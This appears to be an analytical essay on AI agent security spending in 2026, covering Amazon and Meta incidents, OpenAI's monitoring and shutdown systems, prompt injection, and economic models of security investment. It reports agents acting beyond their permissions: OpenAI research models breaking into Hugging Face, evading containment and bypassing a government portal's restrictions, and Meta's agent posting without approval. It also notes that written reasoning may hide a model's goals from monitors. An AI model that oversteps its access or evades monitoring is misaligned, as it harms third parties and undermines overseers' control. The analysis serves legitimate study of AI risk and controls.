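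It is harder to say whether Amazon had under-invested. After the outage it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon said it did this to learn from the event, not because the impact was large. The gap existed before the outage, so if review was worth requiring afterwards, it was probably worth requiring earlier. But review takes engineers' time on every change, and a 13-hour fault in a cost-tracking page that no customer complained about would not justify much of that time. A better reason to require review is the damage that a similar mistake could do to a more important service. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the new rule covers access by an agent.

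The link to the mandate is even weaker. The Kiro memo came about three weeks before the outage, but nobody has shown that the engineer chose Kiro because of the memo or the weekly target.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone had deleted the line before the meeting it was written for.

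Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

According to internal figures obtained by Business Insider and repeated by NDTV, an incident on 2 March that Amazon's Q assistant helped trigger caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The 5 March outage was larger and led to 6.3 million lost orders. It began when someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process, and AI had no reported role.

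That weakens the claim that AI was breaking Amazon's systems, but arguably supports the claim that the company's controls were not ready for AI. Treadwell traced some of the failures to basic safeguards, such as having two people authorise a code change, that were "either lacking or bypassed", as Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes from the same reporting. When tools help engineers produce changes faster, more changes depend on a safeguard that people were already bypassing.

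Reporters and Amazon also disagree about what the company did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*) that it had no such requirement, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools were false. Yet documents Business Insider saw set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, which required two reviewers for each change and more documentation.

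Both accounts could be accurate. As described, the reset applied to any change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny having a rule about AI even though its engineers, most of whom were supposed to be using AI every week, needed more approvals than before.

The most useful evidence for the critics is a note to staff, reported by CNBC, in which Treadwell acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. The executive had co-signed the memo promoting Kiro less than four months earlier. The note is close to an admission that Amazon had pushed the tools before it had worked out how to use them safely, though it concerns reliability and does not cover the security team's budget.

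Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has not released data that would let anyone check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. An outsider would need the rate of incidents per change, with and without AI. A count of incidents that involved AI would not be enough, because if four in five developers use AI every week, most incidents will involve someone who uses it, whatever the cause.

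### Meta's data exposure

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Information, which saw an incident report, this led to the exposure of sensitive company and user data to Meta employees not authorised to see it, and triggered a major security alert. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

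The two accounts are compatible, since staff may have been able to see the data without misusing it. No outsider is known to have obtained anything, so the harm was probably small. Still, an agent acted without approval, and people gained access to data the company meant to keep from them. Permission to post on an internal forum would look minor on any list of what an agent can do. The company could have required the engineer to approve the agent's draft before the agent posted it, which would have cost little.

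Meta had been counting "AI-driven impact" in its reviews for about two months by then. As with Kiro, the timing fits the critics' argument, but nothing shows that the engineer used the agent to get a better review.

### Whether mandates reduce the use of unapproved tools

Defenders of mandates reply that staff will use AI whatever their employer says. An employee who pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account leaves no log the company can read. A mandate at least draws people towards tools the company has approved and can monitor. Roy Akerman, an executive at the identity-security company Silverfort, told IT Brew that he liked Accenture's policy for this reason.

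Joshua Brown, the CISO of the cybersecurity company Spektrum Labs, expects the opposite. He thinks people will do whatever gets the job done, and will use another tool if the security team has made the approved one too awkward. A mandate adds to the pressure, because staff who want a good review have to find some AI to use.

Which of them is right probably depends on what AI use the employer counts. Accenture tracks log-ins to its own tools, so using an outside chatbot doesn't count. A vague demand for 40 hours of AI use a month, which Brown gives as a bad example, doesn't encourage employees to use any particular tool.

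Amazon's experience gives some support to both. Its developers grew frustrated with limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the company promoted Kiro. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon later made Claude Code available and said OpenAI's Codex would follow, with both running through Bedrock, Amazon's own managed service. Defenders of mandates hope for this outcome, in which staff get a tool they wanted on infrastructure the company runs, but Amazon reached it by loosening a restriction rather than by requiring anyone to use AI.

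Nobody seems to have published data on whether unapproved use falls after a mandate. Companies could check by comparing their network records from before and after, and some may have done so privately. Approval is not enough to make an agent safe, since Kiro, Q and Meta's forum agent were all their companies' own tools. An approved agent is easier to watch and to shut off than an unapproved one, but it may also be more dangerous. A personal chatbot can leak what someone pastes into it, while an agent that the company has connected to its systems could also delete a live AWS environment.

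Even the benefit of monitoring depends on records that separate the agent's actions from the employee's. Akerman approves of mandates but asks how a company will tell which of the two took a given action. If a company gives its agents the same identity and permissions as their operators, its logs may not show which one acted.

### Security teams without extra money

Critics argue, finally, that employers require AI use without paying to secure it. Chris Schueler, chief executive of the managed-security company Cyderes, makes the boldest version of this claim. He told CRN that for three months he had asked every CISO he met what budget they had received to secure AI, and "not one" reported any additional money. Schueler believes companies are telling CISOs either to pay for the work from their existing budgets or just to warn that trouble is coming (Alspach, 2026, *Bigger AI Security Budgets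 Should Be Coming In 2027*).

Gary Brickhouse, the CISO of GuidePoint Security, gave CRN a milder account. He said many security teams don't have all the controls in place and are spending what they have on preventing the worst outcomes while their companies work out how they want to use AI. He expects budgets to rise in 2027.

Both executives work for companies that sell security services, so they gain if customers believe their own security spending is too low. A CISO talking to a supplier also has a reason to say that money is short. And a CISO who gets no new money may still spend on securing AI by moving funds from older projects that matter less. Budget surveys are better evidence than either executive's conversations.

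Even so, lack of money is a poor excuse for firms that have spent freely on AI itself. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that a company with 20,000 developers might spend $200 a month per developer on tokens. That is $4 million a month, which she said no general manager had planned for. According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), the heaviest spenders pay about $7,500 per employee per month. Many of these firms did not exactly choose to spend so much, and some imposed caps once they saw the bills, but they did find the money, at least for a while.

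Brickhouse thinks that chief executives will ask about the return on AI before its security, and that companies will tighten security once they know what they are using AI for. Waiting makes some sense for a firm still running trials, because controls designed too early may protect the wrong things, but it makes much less sense for a firm that already requires regular AI use for promotion.

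## The replies: spending is catching up, and money is not the main constraint

Vendors and employers have two good replies to these charges. The first is that companies pay for security once they can see a danger, so any shortfall is temporary. The second is that extra money would buy little, because the worst weaknesses of AI agents come from how models process text and how much access people give them. The second reply weakens the first, because if extra money buys little security, higher spending shouldn't reassure anyone much.

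### What vendors have paid for since July

OpenAI, which had the worst incident, has the longest list of measures. When it learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running its most advanced models on any research job that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned run on hold. According to its *Path to Astra*, some larger runs for future versions of Astra, its new flagship model, waited longer than two weeks.

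Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its tests while it improved security. This was a reversal, since the company's executives had insisted on speed. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes OpenAI as having "shifted resources towards safety", which fits the report that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Shifting resources may be a better sign of commitment than adding them, since other projects lost those engineers.

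OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In its August post, it gives a figure for only one part of that cost, monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting it during training.

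If OpenAI runs $100 million worth of inference under this system, monitoring adds about $20 million, or about a sixth of the $120 million total. OpenAI says the ratio of monitoring to inference spending varies substantially between workloads.

The 20% applies only to monitored inference, which is part of what OpenAI spends on development. Training also uses computing power to adjust the model after each round of attempts, which isn't inference. If the $100 million of monitored inference belonged to a $400 million research programme, monitoring would add 5% to the programme's cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a 20% increase in computing during development without making this distinction. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the engineers' pay and the cost of the delayed research.

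Monitoring is still a serious expense, because OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers or train its next model. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek.

Anthropic's measures are harder to price. In June, before any of the summer's disclosures, it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Dianne Penn, one of its product executives, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. It stopped its hacking tests in July and searched millions of transcripts for further incidents.

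Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was saying its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This was a bold claim, because less than a month earlier Anthropic had found that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Even if those incidents were operational failures, as Anthropic says, its guardrails did not prevent them.

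Google and Microsoft also sell agents, but there is little public evidence of what either spends on securing them, and none as specific as OpenAI's 20%. Axios reports that all the leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but signing a letter requires no spending, so the case that vendors correct course rests mainly on OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI acted only after harm

OpenAI denies that it simply waited for a disaster, and told reporters that its August measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

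This reply is partly right. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and later held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet the company's safety standards, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. OpenAI took these steps because of what Astra could do, before any report that Astra itself had caused harm, and it deserves credit from critics for that. It is less clear whether it would have done so without the Hugging Face incident a few weeks earlier.

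The events of May suggest that more spending might not have helped. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers security risk management, incident response and loss of control. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and the tests continued for another seven weeks. OpenAI had a policy on incident response before July, but its staff did not treat the early signs as an incident.

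An incident on 20 September was a better test of whether the company has learned. A research model in training found a gap in the network's settings and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that staff took about two and a half hours more to halt the run manually.

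This was a large improvement in detection, since in July OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Stopping the run went less well. If this alert was top priority, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit, set in August, by about two hours.

OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided to retrain the model involved from the start. It has also built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room itself fails, the most advanced research models stop too.

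The claim that companies correct course is true of OpenAI, at least since August, because each failure led to a repair that would have helped with that failure. But learning from accidents is reasonable only when the accidents are small or happen to the company itself. A stray question to a chatbot did no damage, though other cases that came to light in September involved outsiders. In June, according to TechSpot, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed.

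EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, and that the state was asking a court to order safeguards.

### How much outsiders can check

On the day of that report, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its fullest account of its new system. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process, according to 日本時事新聞. If the evidence of safety falls short, OpenAI can stop training or cancel a release.

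This gives someone the power to put security ahead of a launch date, which on paper answers the critics' main complaint. But OpenAI both runs the reviews and describes the results. EconoTimes names one model that OpenAI held back for more work. It would be more useful to know how many models have failed a review, and how many passed despite objections from security staff.

OpenAI is fairly candid about how much remains to be done. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in late September, discusses safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks that are used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". For now the commitment is to write down more of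 the reasoning, which is useful but does not ensure that the reasoning is correct.

OpenAI has also begun to give outside researchers access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even restricted access would improve on the review of the July incident, in which OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look at only one week.

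OpenAI has also said that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports this as part of OpenAI's case for rules that would bind every lab. The disadvantage makes the pause more believable, because a company would be unlikely to fall behind just for show. It also means that OpenAI still faces the pressure Will DePue described, the fear of sacrificing speed while competitors don't. OpenAI resisted that pressure twice in 2026, both times within weeks of one of its models escaping, and may find it harder to resist after a year without such an incident.

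If spending is catching up, it was behind before, so a vendor that pays for the right controls in December may still have under-invested in June. This is also limited evidence about the companies that deploy agents, since most of the new money and effort protects OpenAI's own research systems.

### Why no budget would fully fix prompt injection

Prompt injection is the strongest example for the view that money is not the main constraint. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it, compared it in December 2025 with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. The attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and the site runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the site's own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A firm that pays competent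 programmers to do this everywhere can more or less eliminate SQL injection.

A language model has no such separation, so it has to work out from a text's content which parts to act on. Training can improve its judgement, but a clever enough email may still mislead it.

Vendors' more recent advice suggests that the basic position had not changed by late 2026. In its August guide, OpenAI tells security chiefs to assume that anything an agent reads is untrustworthy, and warns that "instructions alone are a weak defense". It recommends testing whether hostile text can authorise a sensitive action, as well as whether the model detects the text. In November it said that, for its own research models, it could not yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm.

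Better training may not protect agents well enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a malicious email fools an agent once in every 100 attempts, and an attacker can send 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, at least one is almost certain to work. If the vendor spends heavily and makes the model ten times harder to fool, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Another tenfold improvement, to one in 10,000, would lower that chance to about 10%, which is still far too high for an agent that can empty a customer database.

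The same numbers also show that spending helps. Cutting the risk from near certainty to 10% is very valuable, and a firm that spots the first few hundred hostile emails can block the rest. People buy locks even though locks don't prevent every burglary. The lack of a complete fix is a good reason to doubt a vendor who promises one, but partial protection is still worth paying for.

Monitoring has a similar limit, because OpenAI's investigators rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out. Research by scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect the model's goals (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Spending more on this kind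 of monitoring helps only as long as that design works.

### Protection that costs usefulness and time

If some attacks will always succeed, it makes sense to limit what a successful attack can do. OpenAI's guide suggests looking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. A firm could greatly reduce that effect for the account managers' assistant without buying anything, by applying least privilege and having a person send the replies it drafts.

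An attacker could still fool the assistant, but the likely result would be a strange draft that an account manager deletes. At worst, one customer's record would leak.

These limits cost money, but the cost seldom appears in a security budget. Suppose the assistant drafts 300 replies a day and a person takes two minutes to check each one. The checks take ten hours of staff time a day, or $125,000 a year at $50 an hour and 250 working days. If a person would need eight minutes to write each reply from scratch, the assistant saves 40 hours a day without checks and 30 with them. The firm loses a quarter of the benefit, and the manager who wanted the assistant sees this as a worse product rather than a security expense.

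OpenAI faces the same choice with its own staff. When a model moves from the research environment to use by employees, it can reach the internet and the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies less on isolation at that stage and more on alignment, monitoring and other safeguards. Removing all that access would make the model much safer but much less useful to engineers. OpenAI can presumably afford to isolate the model, but it has decided that the usefulness is worth some risk. Firms that deploy agents make the same decision with fewer ways to monitor the result.

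Giving someone the power to stop a launch also takes little money, but using that power could be very expensive. Control Room would have made no difference on 27 June, because OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the tests need not stop, so nobody would have given the order. A deploying firm can give its CISO a veto over an agent's access without spending anything. The first time the CISO uses it, though, a product may miss its launch date, and the CISO will have to explain the delay to the executive who promised that date.

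Still, design and authority cannot replace a budget. OpenAI needed "substantial engineering work" to isolate its research jobs properly, and in August engineers had still not moved many of them to the new environments. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists both "weak access controls" and "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among the security problems that have persisted for decades. Firms have to pay someone to design narrow permissions and update them each time an agent gets a new tool. Money matters less than design only for firms that already have enough people to do this work.

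### Whether delay and lost features count as under-investment

If the defenders are right that the missing protection would require firms to give up time and usefulness more than money, they have rebutted one version of the charge. Critics who say a company's security budget is too small are wrong about the remedy if a bigger budget would only have bought another filter that a patient attacker could get past.

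But the critics' complaint about vendors is that executives won't delay a release for the sake of security. Someone who replies that security mostly requires delay concedes much of this, because they agree with the critics about what is needed and leave open whether the company was willing to do it. Investing means giving up something now for a later benefit, and that can be a month of sales or a popular feature as well as money. A firm that refuses a delay that would cost $2 million and avoid an expected loss of $5 million has under-invested, even if its security team has all the money it asked for.

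The reply works better when a delay or restriction would do more harm than good, as some would. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders struggling to restrain agents that have too much access while keeping them useful. In the earlier example of the assistant that drafts 300 replies a day, a firm might also require a person to approve every record the assistant looks up. If each reply needs ten lookups and each approval takes 30 seconds, that adds five minutes per reply. The assistant would then save one minute per reply instead of six, leaving the firm little reason to keep using it.

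Requiring a person to approve every lookup might not be safer. Somebody who has to approve 3,000 lookups a day will soon stop reading them, and staff who find the assistant too slow may paste customer records into a chatbot of their own. If the assistant can open only the record of the customer who wrote in, approving each lookup adds almost no protection.

Caution can also reduce security elsewhere. OpenAI limited Astra's hacking abilities before releasing it, and acknowledged that this would stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). To limit this effect, it offers stronger abilities to defenders it has vetted. The halt to OpenAI's research jobs after July also stopped safety research, which OpenAI moved to the new environments before other research.

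These are good arguments for restricting only actions where mistakes would be hard to undo, such as sending data out of the company, paying money or changing a live system. OpenAI does something similar with its own engineers. It generally requires those who use its coding agent to turn on a tool that flags potentially dangerous actions for them to decide on, so they don't have to approve every step.

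These arguments are much weaker as a defence of what firms did in 2026, because the controls missing from the worst-documented cases would not have been wasteful. OpenAI's monitor would not have made its models less capable, and a second approval at Amazon would have taken a few minutes. A firm can fairly defend itself by showing that it compared the cost of a delay with the risk and found the delay too expensive. According to the published account, OpenAI's executives gave their two worried employees no such comparison and cited only the need to release the models on time.

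## Who bears the loss when an agent is compromised

A company weighing a delay against the risk of a breach will mostly count the losses it would bear itself. If a hostile email causes the account managers' assistant to send out the customer database, the deploying firm has to investigate, repair the damage and win back trust. Its customers may have to deal with fraud, while the model's vendor may lose only some goodwill. In July, Hugging Face had to clean up after tests that another company had chosen to run.

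Losses that fall on outsiders in this way are externalities. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead rational private firms to under-invest in cybersecurity. Economists have since modelled how this might work with AI. Their models mostly assume that firms know their risks and competently pursue their own interests, so they don't account for firms that simply make mistakes, as OpenAI probably did when it left its monitor off. They are useful for working out what even a well-run firm would get wrong from its customers' point of view.

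### The 37% rule

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security when it counts only its own losses. In the model, a firm protects one set of information, such as a customer list. Each extra dollar of security makes a successful attack less likely, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability) by only one dollar.

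Suppose a breach would cost the firm $10 million, and spending z million dollars on security cuts the chance of a breach to 0.5/(1 + z). With no spending, the expected loss is $5 million. The firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its security spending, a total of 5/(1 + z) + z million dollars. This total is lowest when (1 + z)² = 5, so the best amount to spend is √5 − 1 million dollars, or about $1.24 million.

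| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| $1.24 million | 22% | $2.24 million | $3.47 million |
| $3 million | 12.5% | $1.25 million | $4.25 million |
| $5 million | 8% | $0.83 million | $5.83 million |

A firm that spent the full $5 million it stood to lose would end up worse off than one that spent nothing. The best amount is about 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of probability curves, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, and that the limit is 25% for curves like the one used here. So a security budget much smaller than a firm's likely losses isn't enough to show that the firm under-invests.

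The 37% limit doesn't always hold. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper on the model, credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the rule to many more curves, and Hausken and Willemson with showing that it can fail. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. In Willemson's examples, a large investment is worthwhile because enough spending removes the threat completely or almost completely. Better training against prompt injection doesn't have that effect, but removing an assistant's ability to send email does permanently close one route of attack.

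The limit also assumes that the firm already has basic security. Suppose the firm in the example had to pay a fixed sum for logging and separate agent identities before any other control would work. Without that fixed cost, security leaves the firm $1.53 million better off, so investing would still be worthwhile if the fixed cost were below that amount. Its total spending could reach $2.76 million, or 55% of the expected loss. Firms building agent security from scratch are probably closer to this case than to the textbook one.

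Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on protecting its most vulnerable information. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra security is worth buying only if an attack would otherwise have a chance of success between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, defence costs too much for what it achieves. An agent that reads strangers' email all day might well be above that range. The sensible response would be to reduce what a successful attacker could reach, but the model leaves out that option because it treats the size of the loss as fixed.

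Gordon and Loeb's model is also limited here because it excludes catastrophic losses and assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome. It leaves out conflicts between senior management and the CISO, which Learmount's interviews suggest are common.

Most importantly, the basic model counts only the firm's own losses. If a breach in the example would also cost customers $10 million, the security spending that minimises the combined cost to the firm and its customers rises from $1.24 million to $2.16 million, and the chance of a breach falls from 22% to 16%. A firm that considers only its own costs has no reason to spend the additional $0.93 million.

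### When the fault is too much deployment

Choi extends this approach to AI by letting the firm choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. The firm's profit is:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

In this formula, α is the amount of deployment, d is security spending, θ is the AI's capability, and μ is organisational readiness, meaning how well the firm's processes can make use of AI. The severity of a loss is λ, which depends on how well the firm separates its data and limits access. The first two terms are the value of deployment minus the cost of fitting AI into the firm, which grows as deployment expands. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage if one happens. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more authority.

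For any given deployment, one more unit of security reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm stops buying when that equals 1, the price of the unit, which gives:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

This holds when λθ exceeds 1. Below that, security for the AI isn't worth buying at all. With this much security, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ), and profit simplifies to (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2. The firm therefore does best with:

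α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

With θ = 1, λ = 4 and μ = 5, the firm chooses a deployment of 3 and security spending of 3, and has a 1 in 2 chance of a breach. Deployment and spending are in the model's units, not dollars, and the breach risk includes only the part that comes from AI.

Now suppose that outsiders lose 1.25 times what the firm loses. Choi shows that the best choice for everyone comes from the same formulas, with λ multiplied by 2.25. That makes it 9, so the best deployment is 1, the best spending is 2, and the chance of a breach is 1 in 3. Choi's profit formula also gives the results of some other policies:

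| Policy | Deployment | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Firm's profit | Outsiders' expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own choice | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | −3.0 |
| Same deployment, twice the security | 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Best for everyone | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Best limit on deployment alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

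The firm spends 3 on security in total, more than the 2 that would be best for everyone, but only half as much as would be best per unit of AI deployed. Its main fault is deploying too much AI. Even if it doubled its security budget, its use of AI would still do more harm than good, because outsiders would still bear the risk of that excess.

Choi proves that the firm never deploys less than is best for everyone, and the formula for d implies that it spends too little per unit whenever outsiders bear some of the loss and security is worth buying. Those results are general, but whether the firm spends too much or too little in total depends on the numbers, and Choi doesn't make that comparison. With these values of θ, λ and μ, the firm spends more in total than is best for everyone only if outsiders lose more than about 0.56 times as much as the firm. If they lose less, the firm spends slightly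 too little in total as well.

To represent an AI mandate in the model, suppose an employer raises deployment from 3 to 4 but keeps its security budget at 3. The chance of a breach rises to 57%, and outsiders' expected loss rises from 7.5 to 11.4. The firm's own profit falls from 4.5 to 3.9, and it could recover a little of that by raising its security spending to 4. So an employer that adds agents without expanding its security team, as critics describe, can be under-investing by the standard of its own profit as well as society's interests.

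Choi prefers rules that improve containment, such as least privilege, to rules that only require firms to spend more. Containment rules reduce λ, the damage a breach can do, whereas a spending rule mostly raises d. In the example, if the firm improved its access controls enough to cut λ from 4 to 2.25, the deployment that is best for everyone would rise from 1 to 2.5. But outsiders wouldn't necessarily benefit, because a firm may respond to safer agents by using more of them. Left to itself, the firm in the example would deploy 4 instead of 3, outsiders' expected loss would still be 7.5, and all the gain would go to the firm.

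Choi's main result is that a firm facing severe losses may deploy less AI when the AI improves. If θ rises from 1 to 2 in the example, the firm's best deployment falls from 3 to about 2.3, because the extra authority costs more to protect than it earns. Firms in 2026 don't seem to behave this way, and many have expanded their agents' authority as the models improved. Their losses may be milder than the example assumes, or they may be misjudging the risk. They may also be following competitors, and Choi acknowledges that competition could push firms to adopt AI they would otherwise reject.

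The evidence behind the model is thin. Choi notes that no dataset records how much authority firms give AI as it becomes more capable, so the link between capability and authority is an assumption. A Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, fits this assumption but doesn't establish it. The model also assumes that attackers never adapt, treats all uses of AI as one quantity, and leaves out the possibility that AI helps with defence. If better monitoring by AI made each unit of security more effective, the case for cutting deployment would be weaker.

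### What vendors get paid for

A vendor doesn't necessarily share the losses of the firms that deploy its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one vendor that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The vendor decides how much to invest in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety investments and compete for customers. When the language model causes an accident, the firms, not the vendor, bear the loss.

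The vendor still has some reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it bears the whole cost and shares the gain with its customers when they negotiate the fee. Suppose the vendor charges a subscription and captures half the gain, and the usefulness of its safety data to customers grows with the square root of the amount collected. Tsoy's formula then implies that the vendor collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, provided the firms would still invest something themselves. Per-token fees reduce investment further, because they discourage use and so shrink the gain to be shared. The firms would be better off jointly paying the vendor to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal.

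Competition has the opposite effect on the firms that deploy the model. Each invests partly to take business from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry, so together they invest more than would maximise their joint profit. If competition is strong enough, they also invest more than would maximise Tsoy's main measure of welfare. This takes three firms if their products score 0.8 for similarity on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and eight firms if they score 0.5.

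Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and the value consumers get from the products, but does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the results do not show that deploying firms protect their customers too well. The model also defines "safety" as avoiding accidents such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, which customers are likely to notice. They are much less likely to notice that an assistant has access to too many records, so a firm gains fewer customers by fixing that problem.

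Tsoy also assumes that the firms can make up for a vendor's neglect by training the vendor's model further on their own data. They can only partly do this for agent security, because they have little control over how easily a hostile email can manipulate the model. A vendor's under-investment could therefore matter more than Tsoy's analysis implies.

Only some of the model's other assumptions favour the vendor's critics. It has a single vendor, though real vendors compete and might win customers with a safer product. It also treats the firms as identical and excludes catastrophic risks. Assuming perfect enforcement, Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards for either the vendor or the firms would raise safety or leave it unchanged, but that very strict ones might drive the vendor out of the market or stop firms using the vendor's model.

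### Why a deployer might skip the checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) write in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having a machine do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly if at all because it depends on human time and expertise. As the gap grows, agents do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. They argue that deploying unverified systems then becomes "privately rational", with the firm keeping the gains and others carrying much of the risk.

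In an invented example, an agent saves a firm $5 per task, and a person can check each task for $3 and catch any mistake. Without the check, mistakes cost the firm an average of $1 per task and its customers $4. The firm earns $4 per task without the check and $2 with it, so it skips the check. But when the customers' losses are included, an unchecked task has no net benefit, compared with $2 for a checked one.

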